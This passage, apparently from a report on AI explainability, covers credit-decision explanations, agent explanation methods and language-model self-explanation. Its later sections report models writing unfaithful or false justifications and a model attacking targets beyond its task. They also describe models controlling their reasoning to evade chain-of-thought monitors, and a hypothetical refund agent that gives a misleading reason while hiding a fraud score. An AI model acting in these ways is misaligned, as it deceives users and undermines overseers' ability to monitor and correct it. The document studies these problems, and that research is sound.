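The theorem establishes only that some models are difficult. Ana's lender has no such problem, because any mixture of two applicants who pass also passes. The set of passing applicants is therefore *convex*, and Fokkema and colleagues prove that in this case the nearest change varies continuously. The set of passing pictures is not convex, because the average of a very dark and a very light background may be the same brightness as the person. Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict to arise in most models more complicated than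 a weighted sum, including decision trees and neural networks.

Even then, a lender or website loses little by giving up smoothness. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should come first, and two similar users who get opposite but correct advice are better off than one who gets none. The advice may still look arbitrary if they compare letters. Sending users all their options avoids most of this problem. In the picture example, users below −0.5 would get "darken", those above 0.5 would get "lighten", and those in between would get both. The list still changes suddenly at −0.5 and 0.5, but users very close to each other always share at least one option.

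Another solution is to change what the advice is about. "Increase the contrast" is correct for every rejected picture, whatever the sign of x. The user then has to work out how to do it, which is easy for a photograph but might be hard for a feature like "financial stability".

These solutions assume that the lender knows what an action will do. An extra 1,000 euros of income would get Ana the loan if it also let her pay off 2,000 euros of debt, but not if her debt stayed the same. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* proves that when a lender can't tell from the data which features influence which, there may be no action that works under every possibility, even if one works under some of them. Sending more options doesn't help if they all depend on the same unknown causal link. The lender can only state its assumption about that link or collect evidence about it.

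Some people cannot reverse a decision by any change open to them. Fokkema and colleagues allow any advice in such cases, but a real lender still has to write a letter. In one test in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), 22.2% of the people refused were in this position, so any letter highlighting particular features would have misled them. The lender could instead check for such cases and tell these applicants that nothing they can change would be enough.

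### The cost of an exact explanation

Some explanations are easy to define but take too long to compute. Computer scientists call a problem *intractable* if, with every known method, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger.

A model that is easy to read can still be hard to explain exactly. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) shows that if features are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output. For Ana's score, that average is easy to find by putting the average applicant into the formula, which gives 425. Logistic regression, a common credit model, turns a sum like Ana's score into a probability. This makes exact SHAP values intractable, because putting in the average applicant no longer gives the average output.

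How hard an explanation is to compute can also depend on whether it explains the score or the decision. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) examines models that add up a separate contribution from each feature, and finds that this is true only of SHAP among the explanations it compares. Ana's weights for the score took three multiplications, while her weights for the refusal took a table that would double in length with every added feature. But if the formula awards only whole points, scores from 50 to 650 can take at most 601 values, and a program can count how many combinations lead to each total without going through them one by one. A lender with an ordinary scorecard therefore can't use intractability in the general case as an excuse.

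The variants of Shapley values are usually either all tractable to compute or all intractable, but *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) identifies settings in which one variant is strictly harder to compute than another. A regulator that prescribed a particular variant could make exact explanations impractical for some models.

Lenders can avoid most of this computation by accepting an approximation. When a program estimates Shapley values by sampling, quadrupling the number of runs roughly halves the error. The estimate is accurate enough for a notice unless two factors are nearly tied, in which case it may rank them in the wrong order.

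Explanations in some formats are also easier to check than those in others. Anyone with access to the model can verify a proposed counterfactual by running the model once, although finding the nearest one may be hard. A sufficient reason is much harder to verify, because it has to hold for every combination of values the remaining features can take.

### Short explanations of complicated models

The most sweeping claims are in Rao's *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025). Like Rudin, Rao defines an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the whole model. Rao measures a function's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The central theorem is that an explanation significantly less complex than the model must differ from it for at least one input. The proof is that if the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program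 would also compute the model, so the model would be no more complex than its explanation.

The Complexity Gap Theorem is correct but covers less than its name might suggest. It guarantees only one input on which a model and a simpler explanation of it differ, and that input may never occur. Kolmogorov complexity also can't be computed in general, and a network with millions of parameters may compute something simple. It also doesn't measure how easily people understand something. Anyone can use a phone book, for example, even though no short program can generate its contents.

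Rao then tries to show that the errors can be large. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, a complete table of the model's answers takes 1,048,576 bits. Rao claims that if the answers are random, then almost certainly any explanation even slightly shorter than the table is wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. The proof supports this only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, or 189,000 bits. That is still far more than the 17 bits needed to number the notices at the start of this section. But a lender has no use for random answers, because data on past borrowers would then not help it predict how new ones will behave. Any model that predicts well relies on some regularity, which an explanation can also use.

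Another argument concerns smooth functions of many features. One can approximate such a function by dividing its inputs into small cells and listing one value per cell. Ten divisions per feature make 1,000 cells for three features and 10²⁰ for twenty. This shows that a long explanation is enough, but not that it is necessary, since a weighted sum of 20 features needs only 21 numbers. Rao also gives a lower bound meant to prove that a long explanation is necessary. The bound can't be right as stated, because it applies to every smooth function, including one that gives all applicants the same score.

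Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible error. The proof requires the error to become non-negligible as models get more complex, but the bound it uses doesn't grow with complexity. Suppose Ana's lender uses an enormous table of random numbers to add less than 0.001 points to each score. The model is now as complex as the table, but the old formula still explains every score to within 0.001 points.

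For yes-or-no decisions, Rao's worst-case measure gives the maximum error if an explanation is wrong about even one applicant. Under that measure the conclusion is true, but it means only that a simple imitation of a complex model can't be perfect. A regulator could instead measure the share of applicants for whom the explanation is wrong, and that share could be tiny. Even so, nobody can promise a short and accurate imitation of every possible model, since the possible models include random tables.

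Rao suggests that the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for high-risk systems may be contradictory for this reason. But a person can interpret one output without a substitute for the whole system. Rao's own analysis allows for this, since a single number describes a smooth model to any desired accuracy in a small enough neighbourhood of one applicant.

Some of the practical advice is sound even without the theorems, such as setting separate requirements for auditors and for the people affected. A regulator that asks for a simple imitation of a model should specify how much error it will accept and how to measure that error. It doesn't need to allow for error when it asks for a counterfactual about a single decision.

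## How is an agent's behaviour explained?

Ana's lender scores her application once, so the formula and her three numbers are enough to explain the refusal. An agent acts over many steps, and the reason for one step may lie in a later one. A delivery robot in a hospital may turn left at a junction because of where the corridor leads and what it will do there, or because the other corridor is crowded, and the crowd may be gone by the time someone asks. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) attribute the difficulty of explaining an agent's behaviour to changing environments and to rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them, in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

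An explanation of why a robot turned can cite a goal, a rejected alternative or an expected consequence. Whether the robot's program contains any of these in readable form depends on how its developers built it.

### Reasons and causes

The psychologist Bertram Malle studies how people explain each other's behaviour. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) summarises his account. In his account, people explain unintentional behaviour by its causes, such as a wet floor that made someone slip. About three in four explanations of intentional behaviour give *reasons*, the beliefs and desires behind it, as in "I'm boiling water because I want to make spaghetti." Some of the rest give the *causal history* of the reasons, such as the cook having grown up in Italy. Others give *enabling factors*, which explain how the action could succeed, such as the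 hob working.

The explanations of Ana's refusal describe what produced an output rather than its purpose, so they are closer to the wet floor example than to the spaghetti one. That is reasonable for a formula, but when a robot turns left, people usually want to know the purpose of the turn.

### Agents with explicit goals

Some agents have purposes that a program can look up. In the *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) design, beliefs are stored information about the world, desires are goals, and intentions are the plans the agent has committed to. Developers typically arrange the goals in a *goal-plan tree*. Each goal branches into either steps, all of which the agent must carry out, or options, from which it picks one. An option can have a condition for choosing it.

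*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the example of an agent that wants coffee. The agent can get free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, use its colleague Ann's machine if she is in her office, or buy coffee at a shop. It can take its own card to the kitchen or borrow one. In one scenario, Ann is out, the agent has money, and both cards are available. The agent takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee.

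Why did it take its own card? An earlier method by Winikoff and others works up the tree from that action and finds six factors:

- The agent wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The new method also uses the foil, the alternative that the questioner has in mind, to filter the explanation. If the question is why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the method leaves out everything about choosing the kitchen, because both actions serve the goal of getting kitchen coffee. It also leaves out the preconditions of earlier steps, assuming that the questioner found those steps unsurprising. The two remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred that card.

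In its basic form, the method infers a preference whenever the agent had another option and didn't take it. "It preferred its own card" therefore means little more than that the agent could have borrowed a card and didn't. Developers can make the reason more specific by adding how each option affects cost or quality.

How much the foil shortens the answer depends on where the two actions diverge in the tree. If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of setting off for the shop, the two actions diverge at the top, so Winikoff's definition keeps all six factors, including Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with the shop. If the questioner names no foil, the method keeps every factor relevant to at least one possible foil, which here is again all six.

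To measure how much shorter contrastive answers typically are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes, using settings based on a published tree for a pancake-making robot. He compared the full and contrastive answers for every action and every valid foil. The contrastive answer could not be longer, because the filter only removes factors. Once full answers exceeded ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length, so the difference kept growing. Contrastive answers were also much shorter for two trees from a planning competition, one for a lift and one for a logistics company. These results do not show that the remaining factors are the ones people want.

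### What people made of the shorter answers

Winikoff also ran an online study. He received 161 responses and analysed 104, after excluding 30 for failed attention checks and 27 for inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read three scenarios about the pancake robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, one got contrastive explanations, and one got none. In scenario 2, for example, the robot mixes the ingredients by hand. The contrastive explanation is that it has no mixer, and the full one adds that it wants to make pancake mix and pancakes.

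In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of explanation made no difference.

| Outcome | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
| Preference between the two | Contrastive in scenarios 1 and 2, full in 3 and 4, no significant preference in 5 and 6 |
| Quality and level of detail | No significant difference in any scenario |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | Median 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot (p = 0.009), 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.042) |
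| Feeling of understanding | Higher in scenario 2 only (p = 0.041) |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher in scenarios 1 (p = 0.005) and 2 (p = 0.040) only |

All participants answered the preference question, including those who had seen no explanations before. The result for understanding is weak because, with six independent tests, chance alone produces at least one p-value below 0.05 about a quarter of the time.

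Neither type of explanation significantly increased trust compared with no explanation. The group without explanations had higher median trust (3.33 in the robot and 3.5 in the drone) than the group with full explanations, but the difference was not significant. In scenarios 3 and 4, people without explanations were significantly more confident that the system had acted correctly than people with full ones (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Contrastive explanations did not differ significantly from no explanation.

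Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. This is plausible, but the evidence against full explanations is modest because he corrected the p-values only for comparing three groups, not for testing six scenarios.

Some of the explanations were also odd. In scenario 3, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The foil was flipping it by throwing, and the contrastive answer is that the robot has a spatula. Winikoff notes that participants may not have had this foil in mind, and that the filter removed the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. In scenario 4, the drone has agreed to guide a rescuer but flies to a charging station. The contrastive answer explains why it didn't charge immediately (it wasn't at the station) but leaves out its low battery, so it doesn't explain why the drone left the rescuer.

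The full explanations for scenarios 5 and 6 also had a problem, because they mention a task to guide the rescuer when the drone is delivering supplies. This may have reduced trust in the drone, so the results for the robot are better evidence that the shorter explanations themselves caused the difference. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil, which would have helped in scenarios 3 and 4.

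### Splitting up the reward

Many agents have no goal-plan tree. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in every state. Many such agents estimate a value Q(s, a) for each action a in state s, which is the total reward they can expect if they take that action and then follow their policy, with later rewards usually counting for less. If the hospital robot's values are 5 for left and 3 for right, it goes left, but the two numbers don't show what makes left better.

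Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into meaningful types and have the agent learn a value for each type c:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The robot might have three types:

| | Progress | Safety | Battery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | −1 | −2 | 5 |
| Right | 10 | −6 | −1 | 3 |
| Left minus right | −2 | +5 | −1 | +2 |

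The last row is the *reward difference explanation*. With ten or more types it would be long, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Left loses 2 on progress and 1 on battery, 3 in total, so its advantage of 5 on safety is sufficient alone. They also include the smallest set of disadvantages that shows why every listed advantage is needed, choosing larger disadvantages if there is a choice, which here means progress. The robot's explanation is then that left is safer, although right would make better progress.

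The explanation depends on how the developers divided the reward. Suppose they had split safety into avoiding people and avoiding objects, and going left gained 2.5 on each. Neither gain alone would outweigh the loss of 3, so the explanation would need both advantages, and both disadvantages to show why one advantage wasn't enough. The robot would make the same choice, but its explanation would have four parts instead of two. Developers also have to split the reward before training starts, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, so nobody can apply the method to a finished agent from outside.

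The training method matters as well. One method, called HRA, learns the values for each reward type as if that type alone would determine all later actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid world where an agent stands just below a treasure. Moving up would collect the treasure and end the game, but the HRA agent keeps walking into a wall. Its values show that it expects to get both the treasure and some gold by staying in the game, because the gold values are learned as if it will go for the gold and the treasure values as if it will go for the treasure. It gets neither. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead work out which next action is best overall and use that action to update every type's value. They prove that this converges to the correct value for each type when the values are stored in a table.

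The HRA agent's values are a faithful explanation of its choice, because the agent adds them up and picks the action with the highest total, but they are a poor forecast of what the action will lead to. Someone who reads "gold" as a consequence of walking into the wall will be misled, but a developer can use the same values to find the fault.

Explanations can expose an agent's wrong priorities. In a spacecraft-landing game, developers often add small extra rewards to guide learning, such as a reward for slowing down. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that these extra rewards almost entirely determined what their agents did, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. The agents landed safely, so their behaviour alone would not have revealed this.

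### Showing selected moments

Reward decomposition explains one choice at a time. To give an overall impression of an agent, a *policy summary* shows what it does at a few selected moments. HIGHLIGHTS, a method for choosing them, originally measured the importance of a state s as

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

A moment is important if the best action is much better than the worst. At the robot's junction, the difference is 2. If the robot could also drive down a staircase, with a value of −50, the difference would be 55, even though its real choice would still be between left and right. For Pac-Man, which has several useless actions, Septon and colleagues compare the best action with the second best. By that measure, the difference at the junction would stay at 2 even with the staircase.

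One study tested HIGHLIGHTS, which selects important moments from an agent's behaviour, together with reward decomposition, using a driving game (127 participants) and Pac-Man (159). Participants saw either important or randomly chosen moments, with or without bar charts of the values for each reward type, and had to work out the agents' priorities. The charts significantly improved their answers in both games. Showing important moments helped significantly only in Pac-Man, and only when there were no charts.

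Septon and colleagues claim that the combination helps when an agent's priorities are close. For a driving agent that got slightly more reward for speeding up than for changing lanes, people with both were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for people with charts of random moments. The confidence intervals, 41–69% and 34–54%, overlap too much to support the claim. Septon and colleagues also acknowledge that the task may have favoured the charts, because people had to identify the agent's priorities and the charts show something very close to them.

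A summary of important moments can also mislead viewers about how often a robot is in danger. A robot that spends nearly all its time in empty corridors might appear in the summary only beside staircases and crowds.

### Modelling the effects of actions

A reward value doesn't show how an action leads to a reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) addresses this with a causal model in which an agent's actions influence other variables. Turning left would leave fewer people near the hospital robot, which would lower the risk of a collision and so increase the safety reward. The answer to "why left?" gives this chain of effects. To answer "why not right?", a program works out what turning right would have led to and reports how that differs from the effects of turning left.

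In a study of 120 people, such explanations helped them predict what an agent would do and got better ratings than the alternatives, but did not significantly increase trust. The agents were playing StarCraft II, a strategy game, according to the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

The program learns how strong each influence is, but a person has to specify beforehand which variables affect which. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) removes this requirement by learning the structure from data. A person must still divide the environment into variables, which is easy in a game with a list of units and buildings but much harder with raw camera images.

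### Attributing intentions from outside

An auditor may have no access to an agent's values, reward or code. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use *intention-aware policy graphs* to explain an agent's behaviour from observations alone. A person first chooses a vocabulary for describing situations, such as "holding a parcel" and "at reception". A program then counts how often the agent takes each action in each situation and which situation follows. The situations and the transitions between them form the graph.

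The person also proposes *desires*. A desire consists of a set of situations and an action that would fulfil it there, for example handing over a parcel at reception. The agent's *intention* to fulfil desire d from situation s is the probability that it will do so:

I_d(s) = Σ_p P(p) × P(a_d | end of p)

The sum covers all paths p from s to a situation where the agent can fulfil the desire, and a_d is the action that fulfils it. Suppose the robot picks up a parcel, drives to reception 90% of the time, and hands the parcel over in 80% of those cases. If it never delivers otherwise, its intention to deliver is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 at pickup and 0.8 at reception. The program can explain that the robot drives to reception because this raises the probability of delivery from 0.72 to 0.8.

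The auditor sets a threshold below which the program attributes no intention. With a threshold of 0.5, the program attributes an intention to deliver from the moment the robot picks up the parcel, while with 0.75, it attributes that intention only at reception. A higher threshold makes the attributed intentions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried this on Overcooked, a game in which two agents make and deliver onion soup. They proposed three desires: starting a pot of soup, adding onions to it, and delivering the soup. With a threshold of 0.5, one agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time and a 91% chance of fulfilling it. In another kitchen, the agents that mostly delivered soup had an attributed intention only 15% of the time, because they appeared idle for most of the game.

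In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) apply the method to 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. Some of the desires they propose are unsafe, such as ignoring pedestrians. A car fulfils one version of this desire if it does anything other than brake while travelling at medium or high speed with a pedestrian ahead.

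### Description or prediction?

The coffee agent's explanation refers to a goal that its program stores and uses, but the car may store nothing that corresponds to a desire to ignore pedestrians. An observer would attribute this desire both to a car that failed to detect a pedestrian and to one that detected the pedestrian and kept going. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that desires are a human observer's hypotheses and warn that attributing intentions to opaque agents can be dangerous, but they defend the practice as useful.

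Their tests measure how well the graph predicts behaviour. The 91% is an estimate calculated from the graph's transition probabilities, not a count of fulfilled intentions in new games. A high figure isn't evidence that an agent has a goal, because an agent that acted at random also scored well. The random agent was recognisable because it had an attributed intention less than 0.1% of the time in one of the kitchens, so the two figures are informative only together.

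A tougher test is to build a copy that chooses its actions using the graph's probabilities, then compare its score with the original's. For the agent with the 77% figure, the copy's average score was within about 20 points of the original's 395. For a different agent in the same kitchen, the gap was 108 points, as large as the original's whole score. Adding the partner's position to the descriptions reduced that gap to less than 1 point, which is good evidence that the position matters for predicting that agent. However, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues caution that a copy can score well with a different policy from the original's.

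A desire attributed to an agent can fail to predict what it does. In one game, a desire to deliver soup had predicted an agent's behaviour well. Then, while holding soup next to the delivery point, where the graph would lead an observer to expect a delivery, the agent got stuck trying to pick up an onion from the counter. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that it had learned to keep the counter clear and had never seen an onion there while holding soup.

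For the same reason, the graphs are weak at explaining why an agent took one action rather than another. Winikoff suggests using them for contrastive explanations of agents that have no goal-plan tree. But if an agent has rarely or never taken the action that someone asks about, the graph has little or no data on what would have followed. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say that such questions need a causal model.

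It seems best to treat these intentions as predictions about situations like those already observed. That is enough for a nurse who wants to know where the robot is going. Montese and colleagues also want to use them to assign accountability after accidents, where it is crucial to know whether a car failed to detect a pedestrian or detected her and didn't respond. An investigator would need the car's detection records to find out. With the hospital robot, an auditor could at least try an experiment, such as moving the reception desk. If the robot takes its parcels to the desk's new location, "it wants to deliver them" is a better explanation than "it drives to that corner of the lobby", although both fitted its earlier behaviour.

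## Can language models and the agents built on them explain themselves?

An auditor who watches the hospital robot has to guess why it turns. If an agent runs on a language model, she can ask it, and it will write a fluent answer in seconds, but it is harder to establish what that answer is evidence of.

Suppose an online shop has such an agent handle refunds. Omar wants his money back for headphones that stopped working, and he writes 34 days after they arrived. The agent takes four steps:

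1. It reads the shop's policy page, which allows refunds within 30 days for any reason and within 60 days for faulty goods.
2. It calls a fraud-score tool, which returns 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It sends the case and the score to another language model, the reviewer, which answers "refuse".
4. It refuses the refund.

Just before refusing, the agent writes a note that Omar doesn't see: "Day 34, outside the standard window. Faulty goods have 60 days. Reviewer recommends refusing. Refuse." When Omar asks why, it replies that his request came after the 30-day limit.

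### Three things people call the explanation

The private note is *reasoning text*, also called a chain of thought. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, so the note is an input to the decision as well as a description of it. If a problem is too long for the model to solve without writing anything down, the text has to contain some of the work, which makes it evidence of what the model had worked out before it answered. It may still be incomplete, because the model does a lot of computation between one word and the next. The fraud score was also in the agent's input but is missing from the note.

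The reply to Omar is an *account requested afterwards*, which the model generates from the conversation so far and the question "why?". It might reply much the same way if an employee had refused the refund and somebody had pasted the file into the conversation. Such an account is evidence of which reasons the model can fit to the case, though the reason it gave Omar doesn't fit the policy on faulty goods.

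The *record*, or log, lists the pages the agent read, the tools it called and what they returned. Ordinary software around the model writes the log, so the fraud score appears there whatever the model writes. A complete log is good evidence of what happened and in what order, but it doesn't show which step changed the outcome. The coffee agent's program also stored its goals and options, so its developers could look up why it went to the kitchen, but a language model has no such list.

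### Testing an account by changing the input

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a reason and checking whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. Among the cases where the answer switches to C, they count how many explanations mention the hint. If the hint changes 200 answers and the model mentions it in 50 of them, the score is 25%. Models sometimes change their answers without any hint, so careful researchers also allow for chance switches.

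Miles Turpin, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They showed models a few solved examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern.

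A low score is strong evidence that the explanations leave something out. The test covers only the reason that the researchers planted, so a high score is weaker evidence that the explanations are complete. An explanation could mention the professor and still omit other influences that the researchers did not test.

Other tests change the reasoning text. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after someone corrupts a step, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. The shop could test the agent's note by deleting the sentence about the reviewer. It could also test the reply to Omar by changing the delivery date to 20 days ago. If the agent still refused, the 30-day limit could not have been the whole reason.

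### What reasoning models leave out

Reasoning models are language models trained to write at length before they answer. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave two of them test questions with hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in a Brazilian magazine. In another experiment, when the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hints.

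*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) had found a few months earlier that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other language models do. The two results are compatible, since a model can mention cues more often than others and still leave out most of them. The earlier paper also suggests that rewarding models by fixed rules encourages faithful reasoning. Anthropic's experiment with wrong answers is a reason to doubt that this works in general, because the models rewarded in that experiment gave invented arguments.

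A single percentage per model also hides a lot of variation. *Lie to Me* cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Someone who tested only harmful hints would have called the model's reasoning very faithful.

In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava challenged the hint test. They showed that a hint can shape the steps a model writes even if the model never mentions it, as Exame reports. For instance, a hint that the answer is C might lead a model to try C first and find a real argument for it. That argument could then contribute to the model's answer, though the text wouldn't show why the model tried C first. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other measures of faithfulness.

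The low percentages are therefore better evidence that models' reasoning text omits influences on their outputs than that the text has no effect on those outputs. That distinction is useful to people studying how models work, but it won't help Omar, who can't dispute a fraud score that nobody has told him about.

### Reading the reasoning to catch misbehaviour

Developers also use reasoning text for supervision. A monitor, usually another language model, reviews what an agent writes and does, and flags anything suspicious. *Monitorability* is how well monitors can detect what they are looking for, such as an action that will cause harm. Monitoring requires less of the text than explanation does, because a monitor may need only one revealing sentence.

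In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should invest in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safety methods. They concede that it misses some misbehaviour and warn that it may be fragile, so they recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

One example of its value comes from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI put GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, into simulated networks and checked whether it would attack targets outside its task. The model often recognised the limits of the task in its reasoning and went beyond them anyway, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. A log of its actions would have shown the attack but not whether the model had recognised the limits. Investigators lacked this kind of information about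 the car that didn't brake for a pedestrian.

Reasoning text can also make a monitor worse. In another simulation that Exame describes, a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference, so 51% can't be treated as a general rate. AISI points out that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. But Exame also mentions tests in which the reasoning helped monitors find problems they had missed in the actions alone.

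Evidence from 2026 suggests that reasoning text is becoming less reliable for this purpose. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models could do little to change their written reasoning when told to. OpenAI found this reassuring, because a model that can't control the text can't easily tailor it for a monitor.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that monitorability had decreased since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its reasoning text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In one group of tests, Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol, according to Financial Express. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's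 documentation as calling the decrease "substantial".

OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. Across its evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and OpenAI saw no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and wants auditing methods that don't depend on the reasoning text.

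In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Better training on raw text and some changes in architecture improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports a similar trend in AISI's own testing, with several of the properties that make systems monitorable weakening.

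The best argument for trusting a model's written reasoning as an explanation is that the model needs it to solve the problem. As models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, that argument covers fewer cases. It never covered refund decisions very well, because refusing Omar a refund takes no long calculation.

Reasoning text is useful evidence, but a recipient can't rely on it alone as an explanation. The presence of a reason in the text is more informative than its absence. If the agent had written "fraud score too high, but cite the deadline", the shop would have had a strong reason to investigate, but the lack of such a sentence doesn't show that the score played no part.

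### Why feature weights don't fit a whole run

The lender could explain Ana's refusal by computing factor weights, without any self-explanation. The shop could try the same for its agent's last step by measuring how much each part of the input contributed to the word "refuse". The reviewer's answer would probably get a large weight. But the reviewer had seen the fraud score, and the weights for the last step wouldn't show where the reviewer's answer came from.

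Chaduvula and colleagues raise this objection to explaining an agent by ranking its inputs. They accept that weights for single steps can be informative, but only together with the list of possible actions, the agent's state at that point, and a way to combine the steps into an account of the run.

The first of three experiments was an ordinary prediction task, sorting job advertisements into IT and non-IT. After slight changes to the advertisements, a simple model's feature rankings stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. A small neural network's rankings changed more, with an average correlation of 0.61.

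The second experiment used the records of two agents, one handling 50 airline customer-service tasks and the other 33 tasks that involved finding information on websites. GPT-5 read each record without access to the run's outcome and flagged six kinds of fault, such as choosing an unsuitable tool. For the airline agent, the fault most closely linked to failure was inconsistent *state tracking*, meaning that the agent loses track of the facts, for example by relying on an outdated booking.

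| Airline agent | State-tracking fault |
|---|---|
| Share of failed runs with the fault | 52.6% |
| Share of successful runs with the fault | 19.4% |
| Success rate with the fault | 37.5% |
| Success rate without the fault | 73.5% |

The fault was 2.7 times as common in failed runs. Chaduvula and colleagues write that it reduces the probability of success by 49%, which is the relative difference between 37.5% and 73.5%. "Reduces" is too strong, because a difficult task could cause both the fault and the failure.

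The samples are also small. These percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes, although the paper's overview of the same agent lists 22 and 28. On the first count, the fault occurred in 10 of the 19 failed runs and 6 of the 31 successful ones. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is modest evidence given that this was the strongest result among six faults. The website agent succeeded only twice, so its results are very weak evidence. GPT-5 flagged a poor choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, but flags placed at random would miss both successes 29% of the time.

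The third experiment combined the two approaches. Chaduvula and colleagues reduced every airline run to six yes-or-no flags, fitted a model to predict success from them, and computed SHAP values for that model. The flag for whether the agent's actions matched the goal ranked first (0.47), followed by those for state tracking and correct use of tools (both about 0.42). A developer can use this ranking to decide what to work on, but not to find out what went wrong in a particular run.

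This experiment illustrates the argument but doesn't really test it, because it applied SHAP only to the small model that predicts success, not to the agent's own choices. The argument is still convincing, because a summary of 50 runs can't explain any one of them.

They propose delivering an explanation as a packet that also includes the evidence behind it and signs of how reliable it is. For Omar's refund, the packet could contain the reason for the refusal, the log, and a note on whether the agent refuses again when the shop repeats the run.

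### Stated reasons at the poker table

A log lets someone compare an agent's stated reasons with what it did. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play poker against each other and against five simple programs with fixed strategies. Before each move, a model had to write a short reason and fill in a form with its intended action and its claims about the situation. A language model acting as auditor then compared what the player had written with its move and with facts about the game, such as the estimated chance of winning.

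The auditor judged an explanation to be *rationalised* if it contradicted the action or the facts, gave an implausible reason, or omitted a belief that should have mattered. This applied to 31% of the explanations given before any shared cards were on the table and 61–65% of those given afterwards. The rate was 77% for high-risk moves and 38% for the others. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful to the decision process as the game gets more complicated.

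The audit doesn't quite measure that, because it compares the explanation with the move and the cards, not with the model's computation. A model could fail by playing badly for exactly the bad reasons it gives, or pass by attaching a sensible reason to a sensible move, even if that reason played no part in the choice. A separate rule-based check counted all 278 high-risk moves as rationalised, which suggests that its result depended more on the move than on the explanation. The audit's numbers are better read as showing how often a model's stated reasons fail to support its move. That is still useful, because a reason that doesn't support the move is a poor explanation even if the model acted on it.

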